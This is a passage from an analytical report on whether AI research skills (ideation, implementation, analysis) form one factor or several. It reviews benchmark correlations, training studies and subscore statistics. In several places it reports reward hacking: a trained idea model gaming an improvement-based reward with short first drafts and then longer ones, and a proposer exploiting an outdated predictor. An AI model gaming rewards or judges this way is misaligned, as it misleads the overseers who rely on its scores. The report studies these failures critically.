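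*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) scores the submitted feature in three ways. Rank measures how strongly the feature responds to the concept compared with all other features. Activation measures how well it distinguishes the concept from similar text. Steering measures whether artificially strengthening the feature makes the model write about the concept or, in this example, write in Portuguese.

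They compared four of their ten agents with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of model capability.

| Model | General index | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.89 | 29.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 51 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.11 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.03 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47 | 59.6 | 69.5 | 86.78 | 22.4 |
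| Rank correlation with the index | | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Tan and colleagues call the overall correlation of 0.8 strong and conclude that skill at interpretability broadly follows general capability, with some differences in steering and rank. But four models can be put in only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. For four models, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 10

where d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1. Swapping two neighbours moves each by one place, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. There are three pairs of neighbours to swap, so 4 of the 24 orders give 0.8 or more. If interpretability had nothing to do with general capability, a correlation this high would still appear 17% of the time.

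A perfect correlation on any one part has a 1 in 24 chance, or 4%, of occurring by luck. But Tan and colleagues tested three parts, and if the parts were independent, at least one would reach 1.0 by luck 12% of the time. The perfect correlation also depends on Grok 4.6 beating GPT-5.6 Sol on activation by 0.08 points, when each agent's score varied by nearly a point between runs. If they had finished the other way round, the correlation would have been 0.8. The two correlations of 0.4 are no more informative, since 9 of the 24 possible orders give at least that.

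The harness is a confounder here too, because GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex and the other three models ran in Cursor. Sol's position below Gemini 3.8 Flash is the only reason the overall correlation isn't perfect.

Across all ten agents, the rank correlation is 0.88 between the rank and activation scores, 0.73 between activation and steering, and 0.44 between rank and steering. All three scores describe one choice of feature, so they don't measure three separate research skills. On the Portuguese task, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that scored 100 for activation and 89 for steering but 4 for rank, because the feature responded only to Portuguese, but weakly. The agents also differ little on steering, where the top five are within 2.5 points of one another, so noise lowers steering's correlations with the other two scores.

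A separate score for interpreting evidence would have been useful. On the same task, Claude Opus 5 wrote sensible test sentences but then submitted a feature that had responded more strongly to the English control (4.50) than to the Portuguese (3.81). The mistake was in analysing the results rather than designing the experiment, but the benchmark's three scores show only that the chosen feature was bad.

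### AstaBench and the test it could provide

A better matrix for this question would come from testing one set of agents separately on each kind of research work. *AstaBench* (2025) follows this approach. Its 11 benchmarks contain more than 2,400 problems in four categories: literature understanding, code and execution, data analysis, and end-to-end discovery. The code category includes tasks much like CORE-Bench's. Ai2 (2026), the institute that created AstaBench, supplies general-purpose and science-optimised agents and the tools and environments needed to compare them.

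*AstaBench* covers 57 agents of 22 types and concludes that, despite progress on some aspects of research, agents are far from solving research as a whole. This shows which parts are hard, but not whether agents that do well on one part also do well on the others. The correlation between category scores across agents would measure that, though three features of the benchmark's design would affect it.

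An agent built only for literature search has no meaningful score in the coding category, so the correlations would have to come from agents that attempt all four categories. Many of the 57 agents may also share a model or a harness, which would leave fewer independent cases. The correlations would also describe model-harness pairs, not models alone. To learn about the models, one would have to use the same harness for all of them or average each model's scores over several harnesses.

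The discovery category also overlaps with the coding category because of how it is scored. According to *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026), the report, the code and the other files must jointly support each item on the marking scheme. An agent with a good research question but broken code would lose most of the marks, so its discovery score would fall along with its coding score. Literature understanding and data analysis don't overlap in this way, so the correlation between them, in a fixed harness, is the cleanest that AstaBench could offer.

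## Training one research skill and watching the others

Epoch AI's deep and contingent worlds predict opposite outcomes when a developer trains a model on one research skill. The developer could test which prediction holds by scoring the model on all three skills before and after the training. Better code after training on ideation would support a shared ability. If only the ideas improve, the skills are separable in practice, even if their scores correlate strongly across released models.

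Training one skill can improve another by the same amount, by less, or not at all. In the six-element version of Thomson's argument, ideation uses elements 1 to 4, implementation 3 to 6, and analysis 1, 2, 5 and 6. If training ideation raises elements 1 to 4 by one point each, ideation gains four points and the other two skills gain two each. If it raises only elements 1 and 2, ideation and analysis gain two points each and implementation gains nothing. The correlations between the skills are the same in both cases, so we could not have used them to predict which skills would benefit.

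The experiment is informative only if the trained skill really improves, which is harder to establish for ideas than for code.

### DeepInnovator

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepInnovator*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to improve research ideas. They collected 1,012 recent papers in computer science, mathematics, statistics and quantitative finance, and extracted the main idea of each paper and of the papers it cites. The model receives a structured summary of the cited ideas and drafts a new idea. A second language model criticises the draft, the first revises it, and the cycle repeats.

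The training method was reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. A third language model, Qwen-plus, supplied the reward. It compared two successive drafts with the idea in the real paper and scored from 0 to 1 how close each one came. The reward for a whole attempt is the sum of the improvements:

R = Σ (score of draft k − score of draft k − 1)

If a draft always got the same score, the rewards would add up to the last score minus the first. Drafts scoring 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 would earn 0.4, while a model that started at 0.6 and stayed there would earn nothing. The reward can therefore favour a poor first draft. Fan and colleagues noticed that very short first drafts gave larger improvements early in training, and that the model later kept earning rewards by lengthening its drafts, so they penalised ideas shorter than 3,000 characters or longer than 5,000.

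A panel of five language models then compared ideas for 113 held-out papers on four criteria. The paper's headline win rates, 80.5% to 93.8%, are against the untrained Qwen model. Fan and colleagues also compared the trained model with six larger ones, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1, on the same four criteria. The trained model won on more than half the papers in only 8 of these 24 comparisons, one of them by 57 papers to 56. The averages in the last column were calculated for this report.

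| Criterion | Win rate against the untrained model | Average win rate against six larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Feasibility | 87.6% | 15.6% |
| Effectiveness | 92.9% | 54.1% |
| Detail | 93.8% | 61.5% |

The panel and the reward model answered different questions, but their instructions overlap. The reward model's instructions include a warning against ideas that lack concrete implementation details, and the panel was instructed to judge detail by which idea is more completely specified. The trained model did best on detail, so some of its gain may come from learning to write ideas that look thorough to a language model. Favoring such ideas is also a weakness of language model judges on the ideation benchmarks.

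As a more independent check, nine human experts compared ideas in law, education and biotechnology, none of which were in the training data. On novelty, they preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 32 of 40 decided cases (80%), which matches the panel. Against GPT-4o, the trained model won 24 of 41 cases on novelty, which could easily be chance, and only 9 of 35 on feasibility.

So training probably improved this model's ideas, including in unfamiliar fields. But Fan and colleagues tested only its ideas, not its coding or its interpretation of results, so their result is equally consistent with a shared research ability and a separate skill at generating ideas.

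### Research planning and transfer between fields

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on a skill closely related to ideation, writing a plan of up to 750 words for a given research goal. A language model extracted the goals from published papers, along with ten requirements that a good plan for each goal should meet. This produced 6,872 training goals for machine learning. A copy of the original 30-billion-parameter model that stayed fixed during training checked each plan, and the reward was the share of requirements the plan met.

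Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans for 100 goals without relying on that reward. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. They thought it better at meeting the requirements (77%) and sounder in design (73%), but usually found the original model's plan more feasible and clearer about how to carry it out.

Goel and colleagues also trained separate versions of the model on machine learning papers, medical papers and preprints from eight quantitative subjects, then tested each version on the other fields. Training on medicine raised the score on machine learning goals by 15% and on the preprints by 17.5%, relative to the original model. The medical training helped with the preprints more than training on preprints did. Goel and colleagues conclude that the models learned what makes a research plan good in general.

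These scores came from three frontier models using the same kind of checklist used for the training reward. When the three models simply chose which plan they preferred, the gains looked less consistent outside machine learning. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the trained model's plans 29% of the time for both medicine and the preprints, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred them 56% to 69% of the time. Some of what carried over between fields may be a tendency to write plans that satisfy checklists.

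Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their training may mostly bring out planning ability the model already had. This would complicate a test of transfer to coding, because a model that has learned to spell out steps it used to leave vague may code no better, even if planning and coding draw on the same ability.

The paper also includes a rough comparison in the opposite direction, from coding to planning. The Qwen3 models come in a standard version and a "thinking" version that reasons at length before answering. Goel and colleagues suspect that the thinking version's training emphasised mathematics and coding. Averaged over the eight preprint subjects, the 30-billion-parameter thinking model met 27.9% of the requirements and the standard one 27.3%. For the 4-billion-parameter models, the figures were 18.4% and 19.0%. If training on code and mathematics greatly improved planning, the thinking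 versions should have done clearly better. This is weak evidence, though, because the two versions may differ in other ways.

### Learning to judge and predict results

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models to judge research. The model saw the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period, and was rewarded for picking the one with more citations. Training on 720,341 such pairs raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%. An answer counts as correct only if the model picks the more-cited paper in both orders, so random guessing scores 25% and always choosing the first paper scores 0.

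Versions trained only on computer science papers improved in other fields too. The 30-billion-parameter model gained 9.3 points in computer science and an average of 5.7 in mathematics, physics and the remaining fields, so about 60% of the gain carried over. For the 4-billion-parameter model, about half did. These results measure transfer between fields within a single skill, judging papers. Predicting citations is also quite different from analysis, since the model is never given an experiment's raw results.

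Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge as the reward for a separate model that proposes follow-up ideas. Three other language models preferred this model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when the reward came from an untrained judge, so most of the improvement didn't depend on training the judge. The extra 8.5 points suggest that better judgement can help produce better ideas, but because the judgement and the ideas came from different models, testing for a shared ability would require having the trained judge propose ideas itself. Tong and colleagues report that training preserved the judge's general-purpose capabilities, which is evidence against a large loss elsewhere but little evidence about gains in research skill.

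*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) uses a similar method, with a reward model trained on citation data from more than 100,000 computer science papers. It reports that a generator trained with reinforcement learning produced ideas with higher estimated impact than the base model or a model trained by imitation did.

*MLE-World* (2026) trained a skill closer to analysis, which was predicting what would happen when a machine learning program ran. The paper trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 497,056 such programs. On programs it had not seen, the model predicted outcomes better than two much larger coding models without this training, although half a million examples of the same task gave it a considerable advantage. It caught every syntax error, since these are visible in the code. It did worst on programs that ran out of time, because it had to estimate the running time from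 details such as the amount of data.

### Ideas tested in real training runs

People or language models judged most of the ideas and plans above by reading them. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ideas by carrying them out. Its method, LM2LM, trains Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to another language model's design or training. GPT-6 Astra writes the code for every proposal, whichever model made it, so differences in the results should come mainly from the ideas.

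The researchers estimated that running every proposal during reinforcement learning would have cost more than $16 million. Instead, GPT-6 Sol predicted how much each change would help, using records of real experiments. The researchers ran only 200 of these experiments, 100 before training and 100 during it on proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highly.

The test measured how much each proposed change reduced a model's prediction error in a real training run. Autoregressive models write text one piece at a time, while diffusion models fill in or refine many pieces at once. The two columns use different units, so scores can be compared only within a column.

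| Proposer | Average gain, autoregressive models | Average gain, diffusion models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | -7.9 | -4.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 experiment records | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained with LM2LM | 17.1 | 7.1 |

The untrained Qwen model's proposals usually made things worse, but after training it outperformed GPT-6 Sol. On ARE-bench, a related model, GPT-6.1-Sol, led most of the seven stages, and Qwen3.8-27B came last on six. Training on one narrow kind of ideation reversed the order expected from general capability, which is the best evidence here that ideation can change separately from other research skills. The improvement carried over to a family of models that Lin, Wang and colleagues had removed from the training data.

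The trained proposer's lead was less consistent than the averages suggest. On autoregressive models, it beat GPT-6 Sol with records in only 31 of 60 test situations, so a few large gains probably account for much of the difference. Those 60 situations and the 18 for diffusion models also came from ten tasks.

The same experiments show how an improvement measured by a judge can be misleading. In one variant, the researchers never updated the predictor's records. Early in training, it ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time, but by step 128 this had fallen to 37%, which is below chance. Training had steered the proposer towards changes that the predictor overrated. Goel and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. After about 120 steps, their model's own grades kept rising, but the grades from a stronger grader no longer rose with them. They used the model from step 100.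 Without real experiments, it is hard to know how much of the improvement on DeepInnovator or in Tong and colleagues' idea generator has the same cause.

Imitation training often failed to improve the skill it targeted. Lin, Wang and colleagues trained the proposer to copy 300 past proposals, and its average gain on autoregressive models fell from -7.9 to -12.2. When Goel and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate reference plans, its score fell from 12.0% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 29.7%. If a study trained a model on ideas only by imitation and found no change in coding, the reason could be that the ideas had not improved.

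### What nobody has measured

| Study | Skill trained | Scale of training | Skill tested afterwards | Transfer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Improving ideas | 14 billion parameters, 1,012 papers | Ideas | To new fields |
| Goel and colleagues | Research planning | 30 billion parameters, 6,872 goals for machine learning | Plans | Between fields |
| Tong and colleagues, judge | Predicting citations | Up to 32 billion parameters, 720,341 pairs | Judging papers | To new fields, later papers and review scores |
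| Tong and colleagues, idea generator | Proposing ideas | Up to 30 billion parameters, 4,000 papers | Ideas | To later papers |
| *MLE-World* | Predicting program outcomes | 4 billion parameters, 497,056 programs | Predicting outcomes | To new programs |
| Lin, Wang and colleagues | Proposing model changes | 27 billion parameters, 200 real experiments | Proposals, in real training runs | To a new model family |

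The last column shows transfer only within the trained skill. Nobody appears to have trained a model on ideation and then compared its coding or interpretation of results before and after. Transfer from analysis to ideation is also untested, because Tong and colleagues used separate models for the two skills. The table has no row for transfer from coding to ideation, and the comparison of Qwen3 versions is a poor substitute for a controlled experiment.

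LM2LM comes closest to making such a test possible. Its starting model, Qwen3.8-27B, already has ARE-bench scores for code and analysis, so only the trained version still needs to be tested. Higher scores after training would be evidence of a shared ability, but unchanged scores would be harder to interpret, because a few hundred experiments on one kind of proposal may be too little training to improve a general ability.

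## What one factor or several would mean for measuring research in parts

Until someone runs that training experiment, people who build research benchmarks have to decide how many scores to report without knowing its results. Most benchmarks already report several. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, 363 of 454 entries report scores for parts of the task. Whether separate scores for ideation, implementation and analysis are worth producing depends partly on how many factors there are, and partly on whether the reader wants to choose a model or predict when AI systems will be able to do the research.

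### One factor: the same ranking at different levels

If one factor dominates, a cheap general score ranks models on each research skill nearly as well as a dedicated test. Suppose that the general score correlates at r with the true skill, and that both follow a normal distribution. The score then puts two randomly chosen models in the right order with probability

½ + arcsin(r) / π

A general score puts 86% of pairs of models in the right order on a particular skill if its correlation with that skill, r, is 0.9, 77% if r is 0.75, and 67% if r is 0.5. A dedicated test also makes mistakes because its scores contain noise. Its correlation with the skill it measures is the square root of its reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.8 gets 85% of pairs right, slightly fewer than a general score with a correlation of 0.9. At the prices Lin and colleagues used, running all of ARE-bench three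 times costs about $490 for GPT-6.1-Sol and $1,280 for Claude Opus 5.5. A general index built from published scores costs almost nothing extra.

Skills that rank models identically can still differ in difficulty. On average, the seven ARE-bench models passed 86% of data and environment tasks but only 57% of execution tasks. Suppose that one ability determines success at both stages, through the same kind of S-shaped curve as in Epoch's index:

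success rate = σ(0.1 × (ability − difficulty))

If the average model has an ability of 50, the two pass rates imply difficulties of 31.5 and 47. The table shows what happens if ability rises by 10 points a year.

| Year | Ability | Data and environment | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 46% | 15% |
| 1 | 40 | 70% | 33% |
| 2 | 50 | 86% | 57% |
| 3 | 60 | 95% | 79% |

The first curve crosses 50% after about two months and the second about 19 months later, although models rank in the same order on both. So even if there is only one factor, someone forecasting when AI systems will run experiments reliably needs an execution test. They only need to run it on a few models of different strengths to place the curve, and can then predict the other models' results from their general scores.

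The levels also depend on what counts as a pass. ARE-bench's all-or-nothing marking makes a stage with more items harder to pass, and execution tasks have about five items each, while data and environment tasks have two. If items passed independently and at equal rates, the gap between the two pass rates would be much smaller per item, at 94% and 90%. By the same rough calculation, analysis would be the hardest stage per item (88%), although execution has the lowest pass rate. The same effect appears in SciCode, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26% of subproblems but only 4.6% of complete problems, according to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). So a finding that models are worse at execution than at setting up software applies only to particular tasks and marking rules, unless the benchmark puts both on a common scale, such as the time a person would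 need.

A high score on one part of research can also give a false impression of the whole. Lin and colleagues note that Qwen reports 93% for Qwen3.8-Max on PaperBench Code-Dev, which assesses code written to replicate a paper but doesn't check whether it runs. The same model fully completed 38% of the tasks in ARE-bench.

### Several factors: the wrong model and the wrong date

If research skill has several factors, a model with a higher general score can be worse at one part of research. Suppose an index averages eight coding tests and two ideation tests. Model A scores 70 on coding and 40 on ideation, and model B scores 60 and 55. The index gives A 64 and B 59, so a researcher who wants ideas and uses the index to choose will pick the model that is worse at ideation. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its index even if they are very capable in their own domain.

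Forecasts can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose ideation has to improve by 20 points before models succeed half the time. If it improves at the general pace of 10 points a year, that takes two years. If developers put less effort into ideation and it improves by only 4 points a year, it takes five. If skills improved at different rates like this, each would need its own repeated tests and its own forecast.

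An uneven profile is weak evidence of several factors, though. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites research in which models with identical overall scores had very different strengths, but noise alone can produce such differences. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, split a test for trainee teachers into three short forms, each with ten mathematics questions and ten science questions. Of the 384 people who scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science on one form, only 68% did better in mathematics than in science on another. Of those with the opposite profile, about half did better in science on the other form.

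### Haberman's rule for subscores

*When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposes reporting a subscore only if the observed subscore gives a better estimate of a person's true subscore than the total score does. The true subscore is the average subscore the person would get over many equivalent tests.

Accuracy here is the proportional reduction in mean squared error, the share of squared error an estimate removes compared with guessing the average for everyone. This equals the reliability of the subscore, or, for the total, the squared correlation between the total and the true subscore. On the trainee teachers' full test, the mathematics subscore estimated the true mathematics subscore with an accuracy of 0.85, against 0.76 for the total, so it was worth reporting. The reading, social studies and science subscores were all less accurate than the total.

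Applying the rule to ARE-bench requires one more formula. If the total is the sum of a model's seven stage scores, its accuracy for a stage is

(covariance of true stage score and true total)² / (true variance of the stage × variance of the total)

Covariance is the sum of the products of the deviations, divided by the number of models minus one. The true variance is the observed variance minus the noise estimated from the three runs. For execution, the covariance is 759, the true variance is 153.5 and the variance of the total is 3,818, so the total's accuracy is 0.98, compared with 0.97 for the stage's own score. For data and environment, the covariance is 174.8 and the true variance is only 9.7, so the total's accuracy is 0.83, compared with 0.41 for the stage's own score. By the formula for pairs of models, the total would order two models correctly on data and environment 86% of the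 time, and the stage's own score would do so 72% of the time.

| Stage | Accuracy of the stage's own score | Accuracy of the total | Better estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.86 | above 1 | Total |
| Design | 0.96 | 0.92 | Stage |
| Data and environment | 0.41 | 0.83 | Total |
| Code | 0.82 | 0.84 | Total |
| Execution | 0.97 | 0.98 | Total |
| Analysis | 0.96 | 0.92 | Stage |
| Writing | 0.89 | 0.79 | Stage |

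Execution has the most reliable score of any stage, but that score adds nothing to the ranking because the total already contains the same information. The data and environment score also adds nothing, because it is mostly noise. The impossible value for the survey stage comes from overcorrecting for noise, and Sinharay and colleagues treat such a subscore as adding nothing.

With only seven models, most of these results could easily have gone the other way, and only the one for data and environment is firm. The margin is 0.04 or less for each of design, code, execution and analysis. The writing score clearly beats the total when all seven models are included, but the two do about equally well without either Kimi-K3 or Qwen3.8-Max. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) criticises Haberman's method for ignoring this kind of uncertainty, and Sinharay's *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*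 (2019) shows how to add significance tests.

Combining a stage's own score with the average of all seven stages usually works better than choosing between them. For writing, the best combination has an accuracy of 0.91. It starts with the average writing score across models, 61.9, then adds 0.64 times the model's deviation from that average and 0.37 times the deviation of its seven-stage average from the mean across models. This raises Kimi-K3's writing score from 47 to 50 and lowers Qwen3.8-Max's from 68 to 65, which narrows the gap between them from 20 points to about 14.

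A benchmark designer can also check a planned subscore in advance. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, used simulations to derive an approximation:

value-added ratio = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × correlation with the rest of the test

The correlation here is corrected for noise, and a ratio above 1 means that the subscore is worth reporting. An ideation score with a reliability of 0.9 would be worth reporting if its correlation with the other research scores were below about 0.91. With a reliability of 0.6, the correlation would have to be below 0.68. Sinharay and colleagues describe a survey of 25 educational tests, 16 of which had no subscore worth reporting.

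### Separating a skill from the method used to test it

Haberman's rule can't show why a subscore is distinct. An ideation score might be distinct because ideation is a separate skill, or because a different judge marked it. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that every test score reflects both a trait and a method, and that separating them requires measuring several traits with several methods. In one of their examples, schoolchildren rated one another, and the ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The 0.74 correlation probably came mostly from the raters' general impressions of one another.

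Another example used verbal and pictorial questions to test knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts. The averages below are calculated from the correlations that Campbell and Fiske report.

| Pair of tests | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same subject, different format | 0.56 |
| Different subject, same format | 0.64 |
| Different subject, different format | 0.47 |

The 0.47 is what all the tests share. Using the same subject adds 0.09, and using the same format adds 0.17. The tests' average reliability was 0.77, so about 61% of the real variation was general, 21% came from the format and 12% from the subject. Two tests in the same format are more alike than two tests of the same subject, so a study using only one format would exaggerate how general the knowledge is. Even the general part may be partly the result of the test method, because all the tests were multiple choice.

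Campbell and Fiske wanted a score to correlate more strongly with another measure of the same trait than with measures of other traits, even those that use the same method. Most of the published data they found failed this test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this test to model rankings on 56 benchmarks, after assigning each benchmark to a concept.

For research skill, the method includes the judge, the harness and the task set. A three-by-three design might look like this.

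| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Language model with a checklist | Human experts comparing pairs | Measured outcome |
| Harness | Each developer's own | One open-source harness | A minimal harness with few tools |
| Task set | Published papers | Researchers' unfinished projects | New tasks that nobody has published |
| Ideation | Judge marks a proposal | Experts choose the better proposal | Gain when one fixed model implements the idea |
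| Implementation | Judge marks the code | Experts choose the better code | Hidden tests |
| Analysis | Judge marks a report on the results | Experts choose the better report | Questions about data with a known cause |

The scoring method can change which system ranks first. Zhang and colleagues describe a comparison of literature surveys written by two systems, DeepResearch and LLM×MapReduce-V2. DeepResearch scored higher on content (4.42 out of 5, against 4.20). But when a language model had to answer questions on each topic using only the surveys, DeepResearch scored 1.97 out of 10 and LLM×MapReduce-V2 scored 3.19.

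The design produces nine scores per model and 36 correlations. Nine compare the same skill under different methods, nine compare different skills under the same method, and 18 differ in both. If research skill is one ability, correlations for the same skill under different methods will be no higher than correlations that differ in both. If ideation is separate, the ideation scores will agree with one another across methods. Because each method changes the judge, harness and tasks together, their effects can't be separated. Judges are the easiest to vary separately, since several can mark the same saved work.

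### How many models and runs

The number of models a study needs depends on the question. Suppose the general ability accounts for 60% of the variation in every score, the skill for 10%, the method for 10%, and noise and the peculiarities of each test for 20%. Two tests of the same skill by different methods then correlate at 0.70, and two tests that differ in both skill and method correlate at 0.60. A study would need about 240 models to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference from one pair of correlations. Campbell and Fiske found that sampling error was still appreciable with 124 people.

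Pooling all nine scores is far more efficient. For each model, the analyst averages the three scores for each skill and checks whether these averages differ by more than the leftover noise would produce. Under the same assumptions, about 12 models would usually be enough to detect a skill effect, but measuring its size takes more. The estimate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way with 12 models and about 5 with 40. These figures assume independent models, so several versions from one developer add less information than the same number of unrelated models. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that more elaborate statistical models of such matrices often fail to converge and blur the line between traits and methods.

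The noise in ARE-bench is a reasonable guide to how many repeat runs are needed. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take between one and six runs per model at every stage except data and environment. More runs don't remove the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so any money left over is better spent on writing more tasks. With 40 models, nine combinations of skill and method, 30 tasks in each combination and six runs per task for each model, the study would need 64,800 runs. ARE-bench runs cost between $0.20 and $5.69 each, depending on the model, so the total would be between about $13,000 and $370,000, plus the experts' time. With 12 models and three runs per task, the study would need 9,720 runs.

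### Why a proxy can fail suddenly

Even a well-designed study describes only the models it includes. A proxy, such as a general score used in place of an ideation test, works because something raises both the proxy and the target, perhaps a shared ability or developers improving many skills at once. If a developer starts training directly on the proxy, its score can rise while the target skill barely improves.

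Suppose five past models have proxy scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and ideation scores of 12, 18, 32, 38 and 50. The correlation is 0.99, and the best-fit line predicts each ideation score to within about 2 points. The next developer trains heavily on the proxy, and its model scores 70 on the proxy but 52 on ideation. The line predicts 68 for ideation, which is 16 points too high. The correlation across all six models is still 0.96, because one unusual model doesn't outweigh the pattern in the other five, so someone who checked only the correlation would think the proxy still predicted ideation well.

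Earlier scores can't reveal this failure, because they come from models trained before anyone targeted the proxy. The failure also tends to occur where it does the most damage, since developers who train on a well-known benchmark are usually trying to lead it. Epoch AI says that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes its index overestimate some models, and it sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

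Training on the target skill can cause the opposite error, making the proxy understate that skill. After the LM2LM training, for example, Qwen3.8-27B proposed better changes to language models than GPT-6 Sol did. A general score that didn't include such proposals might hardly have changed after that training.

A tester can catch both kinds of failure by running a small dedicated test on each new leading model and comparing the result with the proxy's prediction. In the example, the 16-point miss stands out because the earlier misses were so small. The dedicated test has to stay unpublished, or developers can train on it too.
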